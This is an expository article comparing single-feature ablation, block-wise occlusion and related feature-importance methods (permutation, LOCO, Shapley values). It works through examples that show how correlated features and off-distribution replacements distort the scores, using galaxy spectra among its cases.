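# Single-feature ablation and block-wise occlusion when input features are correlated

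## Measuring importance by removing part of the input

Feature attribution methods try to explain a trained model's output by giving each part of the input a score meant to show how much it contributed. Many of these methods work by removal, which means replacing part of the input, running the model again, and recording how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing*. Two of the simplest are single-feature ablation, which replaces one number in the input at a time, and block-wise occlusion, which replaces a run of neighbouring numbers together. The two can give quite different scores for the same model, especially when the numbers in the input are correlated.

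### Inputs and outputs

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained model as a function f that takes a list of numbers, called features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a single score. Removal methods only require running the model, so they work without access to its internals.

In an image, the features are pixels. VGG-16, a much-studied image classifier, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers, and removing a pixel normally means replacing all three. The classifier outputs one score per class, and a higher score means more evidence for that class. An attribution therefore always concerns the score for one chosen class, such as "barbell".

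A spectrum is simpler. It is a single row of numbers, also called pixels, each giving a source's brightness at one wavelength. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) can record 5,000 spectra at once. According to *DESI Data Release 1* (2025), it samples each spectrum every 0.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) from the near ultraviolet, at 3600 Å, to the near infrared, at about 9800 Å. That gives roughly 7,800 features per spectrum. *Searching for Type Ia Supernovae in the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument* (2026) reports 22,720,067 galaxy spectra in the first data release. That is too many to inspect by eye, so astronomers use models to analyse them. A model might output a galaxy's distance, the probability that a supernova is present, or a number for how ordinary the spectrum is.

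Much of what interests astronomers in a spectrum is in its emission lines, which are narrow ranges of wavelengths where the source is brighter than at neighboring wavelengths. A line arises when electrons in a gas drop to a lower energy level and emit light whose wavelength depends on the size of the drop. Each element has its own set of lines. The best-known hydrogen line, Hα, is at 6563 Å. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to Earth, an effect called redshift, so in a galaxy at redshift 0.1 the same line appears at about 7219 Å.

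An attribution map shows the scores for all features in the same arrangement as the input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display for images, in which pixels that raised the output are red and pixels that lowered it are blue. For a spectrum, the map is a curve that can be drawn below the spectrum itself.

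### Single-feature ablation

Single-feature ablation replaces feature i by a baseline value bᵢ, leaves every other feature alone, and records the difference:

Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

A positive score means that the output is higher with the real value than with the baseline. Take a model with three features,

f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3x₃ + 1,

and the input x = (4, 6, 1), for which the output is 8 + 3 − 3 + 1 = 9. Replacing x₁ by zero brings the output down to 1, so A₁ = 8. The table gives all three scores, first against a baseline of zeros and then against a baseline of (3, 2, 2), which might be the average values of the features in the training data.

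| Feature | Weight | Value | Score, baseline 0 | Average value | Score, average as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 3 |

The third feature's score changes sign depending on the baseline. Compared with zero, its value of 1 lowers the output by 3. Compared with the average, the same value raises the output by 3, because higher values of this feature lower the output and 1 is below average. Both scores are correct, but either is incomplete if reported without its baseline.

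For any linear model, a feature's score is its weight times its difference from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the full baseline, which is 9 − 1 = 8 with zeros and 9 − 2 = 7 with averages. The weights alone would be a poor guide to importance. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second weight is almost ten times the first, but if the person put 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, removing the first lowers C by 105,000, while removing the second lowers it by 10,000.

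The procedure needs one run of the model on the original input and one more for each feature, or about 7,800 runs for a DESI spectrum and 50,177 for the image. Methods that try every combination of features need far more, since d features have 2^d combinations. The procedure can still be slow, as Ancona and colleagues mention perturbation methods that take hours for a single image.

Names vary between papers. Ancona and colleagues call the version with a zero baseline "Occlusion-1". In their survey, Covert and colleagues use "feature ablation" to mean a different procedure, training a new model without the feature.

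Block-wise occlusion replaces W contiguous features, or a W × W pixel patch in an image, all at once and applies the same subtraction.

### What it means to remove a feature

A model built to take 7,800 numbers will not run on 7,799, so a removed number has to be replaced with another. The choice of replacement determines what the importance score measures.

One option is to replace the feature with a **fixed baseline** bᵢ, commonly zero, mid-grey in an image, or the feature's average value. This shows what the output would have been with the feature at bᵢ and everything else unchanged. No baseline is neutral in itself. In a galaxy's spectrum, for example, zero means that no light arrived at that wavelength, which is a strong claim about the galaxy. Some image methods blur a region instead, but Covert and colleagues point out that blurring leaves large smooth objects such as mountains mostly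 intact, so the model still has much of the information the method was meant to remove.

**A value from another example.** This method replaces the feature with its value from another input, usually averaging the result over many such replacements. It compares the effect of the feature's actual value with that of an ordinary one, drawn without regard to the rest of the input.

**Shuffling.** Applied to a whole dataset, the same swap gives permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that average many decision trees). One shuffles the values of feature j across all examples and measures how much the model's error rises. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, write it as

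PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where L is the error, Y the true answer, X̃ⱼ the shuffled feature and X₋ⱼ all the others. The question is how far the accuracy of this particular model depends on each example having its own value of the feature. That is a question about accuracy over many examples, whereas the ablation score Aᵢ concerns one output, right or wrong.

Conditional removal replaces a feature with values drawn from those it could plausibly take, given the features left in place. For example, a pixel in the middle of a blue sky will be replaced with blue. This measures what the feature adds to what the others already imply. Estimating which values are plausible is hard when there are thousands of features.

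**Leave-one-covariate-out** retrains the model without the feature and measures how much worse it performs. It needs no filler value because the second model never had the feature. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fixed model from its importance to a learning procedure, which may produce a different model each time. Retraining measures importance to the procedure. It is weak evidence about what the original model relied on, because the new model can find the same information in other features. For a spectrum, it would also require about 7,800 rounds of training.

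A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Let x₁ and x₂ be normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. The target is x₁ + x₂, and the model has learned this function exactly. For the input (2, 2), it outputs 4. Given that x₂ is 2, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A model retrained on x₂ alone learns to multiply it by 1.8, so it outputs 3.6.

| What takes the place of x₁ | Fall in the output at (2, 2) | Rise in mean squared error over the data |
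|---|---|---|
| The fixed value 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A value from another example (over the whole dataset, shuffling) | 2 on average | 2 |
| A plausible value given x₂ | 0.4 on average | 0.72 |
| Nothing; the model is retrained on x₂ | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The first three rows use the same model and data, but the output falls only a fifth as much when the filler has to fit with x₂. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains the gap by separating two questions. A doctor might ask whether a blood marker is associated with a disease at all, or whether it is still worth measuring once all the other markers are known. No single score can measure both. The paper also describes a random forest trained to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features over 731 days. Shuffling and retraining both placed temperature, season, humidity and the number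 of days since the start of the records among the six most important features, but in different orders.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, and asks researchers to report them along with the map. That seems right, and it matters as much for block-wise occlusion as for ablation, since a wider block must still be filled with something.

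### Correlation and interaction

Two features are correlated when their values vary together across the data, so knowing one helps predict the other. The usual measure, the correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation. Correlation is a property of the data and does not depend on the model.

Interaction is a property of the model. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) defines two features as interacting when the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. In f = x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ by 1 always raises the output by 1, so the features do not interact. In f = x₁x₂, raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by x₂, so they do. If x₁ and x₂ do not interact, f can be written as the sum of a function that does not involve x₁ and a function that does not involve x₂.

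When features interact, their scores need not add up to the total change in output, as they do in the linear case. An example is f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), which Sarpong and Commey use for other methods. With a baseline of zeros, replacing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although replacing both features lowers the output by only 1. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1.

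Inputs can be correlated without interacting, and they can interact without being correlated. The model x₁ + x₂ in the table above has correlated inputs and no interaction. Ewald and colleagues give an example of interaction without correlation, in which two fair coins are tossed and the target is 1 when exactly one shows heads. The coins are independent, and neither alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it. Real data usually have both properties. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, predict house prices from longitude, latitude and closeness to the ocean. Longitude and latitude interact, since each is of limited use alone but the two are highly informative together because they fix the location. Closeness to the ocean is correlated with the coordinates, which already imply it, so it is useful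 alone but replaceable.

The effects of correlation and interaction between features can cancel out in importance scores. König and colleagues construct two cases, one with neither correlation nor interaction and one with both (a correlation of 0.5 and a product term in the target). In each case, either feature alone explains half of the variation in the target, and the two together explain all of it. In the second case, the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the loss from the overlap. Fitted models don't separate correlation from interaction either. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* warns that when features are strongly correlated, an accurate model may contain interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data.

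With a fixed baseline, the ablation score Aᵢ depends only on the model, the input and the baseline, not on how the features vary together. The score of 2 in the first row of the table would therefore be the same whether the correlation was 0 or 0.99. Correlation can spoil such a score only through what the model learned from correlated data, or through the odd inputs that the replacement creates.

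### The case for removing blocks

The usual case against single-feature ablation, and for blocks, appears in compact form in Shen and Melchior (2023), in *Multiscale Feature Attribution for Outliers*, a study of anomalous galaxy spectra. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Input features are often correlated. In galaxy spectra, a very small number of variables can account for most of the variation.
2. The signals of interest often cover several neighbouring pixels, as the broad emission lines of quasars do.
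3. Therefore, replacing one feature at a time may miss what matters to the output.
4. Replacing a contiguous block takes out the neighbours along with the pixel, and so should miss less.

Shen and Melchior state the first three steps explicitly. The fourth is a natural inference from what they do next. They introduce occlusion as a similar method that works on blocks, although they then criticise its standard form and propose another. The practical advice comes from this fourth step, which assumes that features that share information are next to each other.

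One step can hold even if another fails. Single-feature scores may be sound even when features are correlated, and a block that covers a whole emission line may still produce an input the model cannot handle. The following sections therefore test each step separately, beginning with correlation.

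## Features that carry the same information

Because the pixels in a galaxy image are correlated, replacing one may change a model's output only slightly, but the size of the change depends on the model as well as the data. Single-feature ablation gives correlated features exactly the scores they should have for some models, but for others it gives a score of zero to a feature that carries vital information.

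### Correlation by itself

Suppose a model adds two features, f = x₁ + x₂, and the two are always equal in the training data. For the input (1, 1), the output is 2. Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output to 1, so x₁ scores 1, and x₂ scores 1 for the same reason. Independent features would get the same scores, because the score wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) depends only on the feature's weight, value and baseline. Although x₂ carries all the information in x₁, the model cannot use it as a substitute because it only adds the values it is given.

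In a linear model, the scores of any n features also sum to the change in output when all n are replaced at once. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n. They compared single-feature ablation with four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. All five methods have the property for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on its task, and they then give the same scores. For such a model, block-wise occlusion adds no information, since a block's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

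Correlated features can even get scores of larger magnitude when ablated separately than when ablated together. A model might measure the height of an emission line by subtracting a pixel beside the line from a pixel on it. The two pixels are strongly correlated because galaxies that are bright in one are usually bright in the other. If the line pixel is 5 and the adjacent pixel is 4, the output is 1. Replacing the line pixel with zero changes the output to −4, so its score is 5. Replacing only the adjacent pixel changes the output to 5, so its score is −4. Replacing both changes the output to 0, so their joint score is only 1. Here the correlation doesn't hide either pixel's effect, and the single scores look too large if anything.

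### Four small models

Ablation is misleading when the model itself can produce the same output without a feature. Four models show the possible cases, with every input equal to 1 and every baseline value equal to 0. The fourth is a crude line detector that outputs 1 if at least three of its five inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Output | Fall when one feature is replaced | Fall when two are replaced | Fall when three are replaced | Rise when one feature is added to the baseline |
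|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Three of five line pixels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the maximum, each feature scores 0 although the pair scores 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with the same behaviour. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 still leaves a sum of 1, so the output does not change. The paper calls this saturation. The gradient is also zero wherever the sum is above 1, so making smaller changes to one input would not reveal its contribution either.

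The product, already met as an example of interaction, has the opposite fault: its scores add up to twice the actual change.

Of the four, the line detector is the closest to a spectrum. Replacing one pixel leaves four bright ones, and replacing two leaves three, which is still enough to keep the output at 1. A map made with single pixels or blocks of two would therefore show zero all along the line, even though the line entirely determines the output. If a fainter line lights up only three of the five pixels, replacing any of those three brings the output to 0, so each scores 1. The fainter line gets the higher scores, and anyone comparing the two maps would wrongly conclude that its galaxy had the clearer line.

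All-or-nothing outputs make this worse. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that if only the correctness of an answer is recorded, removing one item at a time can only label it critical or irrelevant. A smoother output sometimes avoids this problem. Suppose the detector reports a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 4(n − 2.5) and n is the number of bright pixels. The probability is 0.99995 with five bright pixels and 0.9975 with four, so removing one pixel gives it a score of only 0.002. But z falls from 10 to 6, so measuring the output before it is converted to a probability would give each bright pixel a score of 4 and reveal the line.

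*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) points out that when permutation importance is used in classification, shuffling a feature adds errors only where it changes the predicted class. The paper defines a version based on the log odds, which measures the change at any predicted probability. Neither remedy helps when the saturation happens deeper inside the model, as it does in the maximum.

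Trained networks show the same pattern. Ancona and colleagues tested a network that recognises handwritten digits on an image of a zero. They replaced the image's pixels one by one, in one run following the ranking from ablation and in another the ranking from Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient as the input moves from the baseline to its real value. Following the ablation ranking had a larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking lowered the output more. Pixels in the empty middle of the zero had high scores under Integrated Gradients but not under ablation. Ancona and colleagues suggest this is probably because filling in one empty pixel hardly matters while its neighbours are still empty, but filling in several lowers the output.

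They then repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 100 random sets of n features for each of about a thousand inputs per dataset, and compared the sum of each set's single scores with the actual change in output. The two agree by definition when n is 1, but for ablation the agreement got steadily worse as n grew. The test shows that single scores do not add up to the joint effect in real networks. Because the sets were scattered over the input, it does not show whether contiguous blocks would do better.

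### How training spreads weight

Correlation in the data affects a linear model's scores indirectly, through the weights that training produces. Suppose two features are identical and the target is twice their common value. Any weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the ablation scores equal the weights. These three models are therefore equally accurate but have different scores, and each set of scores is correct for its own model.

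Which weights the model learns depends on the training method. A common choice is to penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for (1, 1), 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3). This penalty favours the even split, and with ten identical features each would get a weight of 0.2. The lasso, another common method, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for both (1, 1) and (2, 0), so it doesn't favour an even split. Gregorutti and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the lasso tends to drop most of a correlated set and keep one member at random. The resulting map has one sharp peak, which looks more convincing than ten small scores even though its position is due to chance.

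With real pixels, spreading the weight also makes a model more accurate than relying on one pixel. Each pixel on a broad line contains some of the line's light plus its own noise, and averaging the pixels cancels part of the noise. Small individual scores may therefore be a sign that the model has learned the task well.

### One feature and the whole group

Gregorutti and colleagues calculated how far this spreading dilutes permutation importance. They consider p normally distributed features with variance 1. Every pair has correlation c, and each feature has correlation t with the outcome, whose variance is also 1. The best predictor is linear, and by symmetry it gives every feature the same weight a. The predictor has to reproduce each feature's correlation with the outcome. A feature contributes a directly and ca through each of the other p − 1 features, so

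a + (p − 1)ca = t, which gives a = t / (1 − c + pc).

Shuffling replaces a feature's value by an independent one. The squared difference between two independent draws with variance 1 averages 2, so the mean squared error rises by 2a². The importance of one feature is therefore

I = 2(t / (1 − c + pc))².

With t = 0.7 and c = 0.5, this is 0.44 for two features, 0.03 for ten and 0.001 for 62. Each feature is equally informative about the outcome in all three cases, because t is the same.

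Shuffling the features together gives a very different result from shuffling them separately. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2014) applies the same permutation to every feature in a group, so each example receives all the group's values from one other example. This preserves the relations within the group. If the group's contribution adds to that of the other features, its importance is twice the variance of that contribution.

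The closed form for equally correlated features is a derivation made here from that result. The group contributes a times the sum of p features. The variance of that sum is p + p(p − 1)c, or p(1 − c + pc). Multiplying by 2a² and inserting the value of a gives

I(group) = 2pt² / (1 − c + pc).

| Number of features | Weight of each | Importance of one | Sum of the single importances | Importance of the group |
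|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.78 |
| 62 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 1.93 |

Half of the group's importance equals the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, and this share rises from 49% with one feature to 96% with 62. But each feature's individual score falls towards zero as features are added. Adding up the individual scores does not correct this, because their sum also falls.

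Simulations with random forests agree with the theory. Gregorutti and colleagues trained forests of 1,000 trees on between 2 and 62 correlated features, with t = 0.7 and c = 0.5, and the average importance followed the formula closely. In the 2014 paper, with both correlations at 0.9 and groups of up to 16 features, the importance of the group rose with its size while the sum of the single importances fell. When the features were independent, the group importance equaled the sum. These are simple cases, with the same correlation between all pairs of features. A neural network trained on spectra might not follow the same curve, although the reason for the dilution still applies.

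The figures also overstate the problem for ablation with a fixed baseline. Permutation importance depends on the square of the weight, whereas the ablation score, a(xᵢ − bᵢ), is proportional to the weight itself. If every feature is one unit above its baseline, each of the 62 features scores about 0.02, and ablating them together gives 1.38, exactly the sum of their scores. In a linear model, a block's score can therefore be recovered by adding up the scores of its pixels. The map can still mislead a reader, because 62 scores of about 0.02 are easy to overlook beside a single feature that scores 0.5.

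Correlation distorts rankings in the same way. In one example from the 2013 paper, the two features most strongly related to the outcome have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent features are somewhat less related to the outcome. The formula gives each of the two strongest features only about 0.38 times the importance of a weaker one. If the analyst deletes one of the pair, retrains and recalculates, the other ranks first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the importances after every deletion. They also show that negative correlation between two features raises their importance when both help to predict the outcome. Correlation can also raise the importance of irrelevant features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports that those correlated with relevant features sometimes rank highest.

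### What a score of zero means

An ablation score of zero may be correct. Ablation tests whether the output changes when one feature is removed and the others are intact. For example, suppose we want to know whether a model would still have classified a DESI spectrum as a supernova if a faulty detector had wiped out one pixel. The right experiment is to replace that pixel with the faulty value. If the output stays the same, it would have.

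The outputs of the maximum and the line detector depend entirely on the information in these features and would drop sharply if enough of them were removed, even though each one scores zero when ablated alone. People often take that zero to mean that the model doesn't use the information, which is wrong in both cases.

Statisticians have had a similar argument about leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which retrains the model without the feature. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) shows that in a linear model, a feature's LOCO score is its squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 and weights of 1, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.36. If two features are identical, both score zero however large their weights. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that zero is correct, since dropping one of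 the two does not reduce accuracy, but they expect users to take it to mean that the feature is unrelated to the outcome.

When two features carry the same information, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) and ablation can both give one of them zero importance, but for different reasons. LOCO retrains the model without the feature, and the new model can learn to use the duplicate. Ablation keeps the existing model, so it gives zero only if removing the feature doesn't affect that model. For x₁ + x₂ with identical features, LOCO gives 0 and ablation gives 1. Findings about LOCO therefore do not automatically apply to ablation, although discussions of correlated features often treat the two as one problem.

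In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose as a minimum requirement that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Otherwise, they argue, researchers will make false discoveries. They grant that the right treatment of correlation depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house provide overlapping information about its price. Someone interested in what each feature adds should give both less importance because of the overlap, while someone who wants to know which features are useful for prediction might not.

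Their framework assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest first removing duplicates or choosing one representative for each group. Neighbouring pixels in a spectrum meet that assumption because of their noise, but each could still score close to zero. The assumption is therefore sensible for choosing which measurements to keep, but it offers little help to an astronomer who wants to know which part of a spectrum a model responded to.

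Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, divide the uses in much the same way. When the aim is to select features or decide which data to collect, shared information counts as redundancy and a low score is appropriate. When the aim is to interpret a model, it may be right for several correlated features to score highly. They also prove that, under squared error, LOCO and conditional removal measure the same thing apart from a factor of two, which explains the 0.36 and 0.72 in the earlier example. A redundant feature therefore scores low on both.

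*MCIR* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a score between 0 and 1 that is zero by design when other features make a feature completely redundant. The score did best when the test data contained artificially added near-duplicates, and its results on real data were mixed.

### Sharing the credit

Another approach is to divide the credit among the redundant features. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by adding features to the baseline in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the output. In the maximum, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. Each of the five line pixels gets 1/5.

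Shapley values, however, do not distinguish the maximum from the product. In the product, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each again gets ½, even though the maximum needs either feature and the product needs both. Ablation does distinguish them, giving each feature a score of 0 for the maximum and 1 for the product.

Dividing the credit among features that carry the same information still lowers each feature's score. In Verdinelli and Wasserman's example of d identical features, of which only one has a nonzero weight β, LOCO gives that feature a score of 0 and the Shapley value gives it β²/d. In a spectrum, sampling the same line twice as finely would therefore roughly halve each pixel's Shapley value. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take far more computation than LOCO and offer little added benefit.

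Credit can also go to features that the model does not use. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6. The Shapley method they tested gave the other feature a positive importance. On its own, the unused feature explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance, and it adds nothing once the other feature is present, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 18%. It gets this credit because the method estimates a removed feature from the remaining ones. With a fixed baseline, the unused feature would score zero.

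Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to divide the LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. This gives 0.36/0.36 = 1, the square of the weight, in the example with correlation 0.8, but 0/0 for identical features. They also consider fuller corrections for correlation and call them "a Faustian bargain", because the corrected scores are harder to estimate and depend on combinations of features that rarely occur in the data.

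Du and colleagues transform the features into independent variables, measure the importance of those variables, and then attribute it to the original features. For an outcome equal to the sum of two identical features with variance 1, LOCO gives each feature 0 and their method gives each 4. The outcome's total variance is also 4, so each feature gets credit for the whole signal, and adding the scores would count it twice. The scores depend on the choice of independent variables. The choice behind a classical formula that Du and colleagues generalise would give each feature 2. They acknowledge this dependence and describe their method as a family of measures.

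### Removing features together

A more direct test is to remove the suspected duplicates together. *iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) scores a pair of features by adding their single LOCO scores and subtracting the score for dropping both. A positive result means that the features matter in combination, while a negative one means that each can replace the other. With the correlation of 0.8, each single score is 0.36 and the score for dropping both is 3.6, so the result is −2.88, a strong sign of redundancy. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) splits a LOCO score into a part unique to the feature, a redundant part and a part that appears only in combination with other features.

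The same arithmetic works with ablation scores from a fixed model. It gives 0 for the sum, −1 for the maximum and +1 for the product, so it separates the two models that have the same Shapley values. For x₁ + x₂ at the input (2, 2), it gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 even when the correlation is 0.8, because this model does not use one feature as a substitute for the other. It also gives 0 for any two pixels of the line detector, but this result is misleading because the redundancy appears only when three pixels are removed together.

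Testing every group is impossible for inputs of realistic size. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, observe that an object in an image is still easy to identify with one pixel missing, and that the number of pixel groups to test grows very rapidly. A spectrum of 7,800 pixels has about 30 million pairs and 79 billion groups of three. Narrowing the search requires an assumption about which features belong together. If they are assumed to be neighbours, a three-pixel window has only 7,798 positions. Three of those positions lie entirely on the five-pixel line, and occluding the pixels at any one of them brings the detector's output to zero.

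## Altered inputs unlike anything in the training data

Removing three pixels showed what the line detector depended on because its rule gives a sensible answer for any five inputs. A trained model learns only from its training examples, and replacing a feature or a block can produce an input unlike any of them. The model still returns a number for such an off-distribution input, but the output may change as much because the input is unusual as because the feature is missing.

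### Ordinary values in an unlikely combination

In the earlier example of two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, replacing x₁ with its average changes the input (2, 2) to (0, 2). Each value is ordinary by itself, but when x₂ is 2, x₁ averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so 0 is 2.7 standard deviations below that average. With a correlation of 0.99 it is 14 standard deviations below, and no realistic training set would contain anything like it. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy status across people creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

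When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the model's output is an extrapolation that the training data barely constrain. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training and the target is their sum. The functions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)² both fit every training example, because the extra term is zero whenever the features are equal. Both output 4 for (2, 2). Ablating x₁ by setting it to zero changes the input to (0, 2), for which the first function outputs 2 and the second outputs 22. The score for x₁, measured as the drop in output, is therefore 2 for the first function and −18 for the second.

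The score of −18 correctly describes how the second model responds to (0, 2), but it explains little about how the model computed its output of 4, because the term that produced the −18 contributed nothing to that output.

### A simulation with known coefficients

To see how much extrapolation matters in practice, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula they knew:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

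Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise was small (standard deviation 0.1). The features were independent except for x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a linear model and a neural network with 20 hidden units, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

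The features all have the same spread, so the correct ranking follows the coefficients, with x₁ to x₅ tied. All three kinds of model recovered this ranking when the features were independent. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still recovered it, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient.

More data helped only partly. In a variation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that their average rank, counting from the least important feature, should have been 4. They tried samples of 100 to 5,000 observations. Larger samples removed the error when correlations were weak, but only reduced it when they were strong, and the average rank then never fell below 5. Most new observations, like the old ones, have similar values of x₁ and x₂, so the data still contain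 very few examples of other combinations.

The linear models did well because they, like the formula, have the same slope everywhere. They would not have had this advantage if the true relationship had been curved.

### What happens where there are no data

A simpler simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. Hooker and Mentch set the target to x₁ plus a little noise, so that x₂ had no effect, and again gave the features a correlation of 0.9. They trained 100 forests on 200 points each. Near the training points, the forests' output depended almost entirely on x₁, but in the corners with no training points, where one feature is high and the other low, it also depended on x₂.

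A decision tree divides the input space into rectangles and outputs the average target of the training examples in each one. Suppose shuffling x₂ moves an example from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The correct output is still 0.1, but no training example is nearby, so the tree averages the targets of more distant examples in the same rectangle. If those examples have low x₁, the tree outputs about 0.1. If they have high x₂, it outputs about 0.9, because they also have high x₁. If a quarter of the trees in a forest output 0.9 and the rest output 0.1, the forest outputs 0.3, and x₂ appears to matter.

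That explains why an irrelevant feature gains importance. In the ten-feature simulation, both correlated features were relevant and both gained importance. Hooker and Mentch attribute this partly to the features' stronger joint signal, which leads the trees to split on one or the other more often.

Neural networks erred differently. A hundred networks trained on the same kind of data gave similar outputs near the training points but diverged away from them. Shuffling then raises the error because the outputs vary, with no consistent bias. An ablation score from a single trained network can therefore depend partly on chance variation in its training.

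### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that permutation importance falls towards zero as features become more correlated. Scores were also too high in other simulations. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) used twelve features, of which the first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the rest had no effect. The forests gave the correlated features much higher importance than independent features with coefficients of the same size.

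Strobl and colleagues identify two reasons why shuffling can overstate the importance of a feature that is correlated with an influential one. First, a tree chooses its first split by how well each feature alone predicts the outcome, which favours such features. Second, shuffling a feature breaks its links with both the outcome and the other features. Breaking either link can raise the error, but only the link with the outcome is of interest.

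Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, reran this design and calculated how each feature relates to the outcome on its own. The fourth feature has a coefficient of 0, but its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8 and its correlation is 0.79. The fifth has a coefficient of −5, a covariance of −5 and a correlation of −0.36. If a tree can use only one of these features, the fourth is therefore the better choice.

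Nicodemus and colleagues do not think high scores for correlated features are always a bias. In genetics, markers close together on a chromosome are often correlated, so high scores for the neighbours of a causal variant can help to locate it. The same effect might help an astronomer find the relevant region of a spectrum. But it can also produce spurious signals, as the fourth feature shows. When no feature affected the outcome, correlation barely changed the scores.

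The simulations contradict the formula from Gregorutti and colleagues because they hold the coefficients fixed as the correlation between features changes, while Gregorutti and colleagues hold each feature's correlation with the outcome fixed. The table shows the difference for two features with variance 1 and equal coefficients, assuming the model has learned the true function exactly.

| Correlation between the features | Coefficient fixed at 1: covariance with outcome | Coefficient fixed at 1: importance | Covariance fixed at 1: coefficient | Covariance fixed at 1: importance |
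|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

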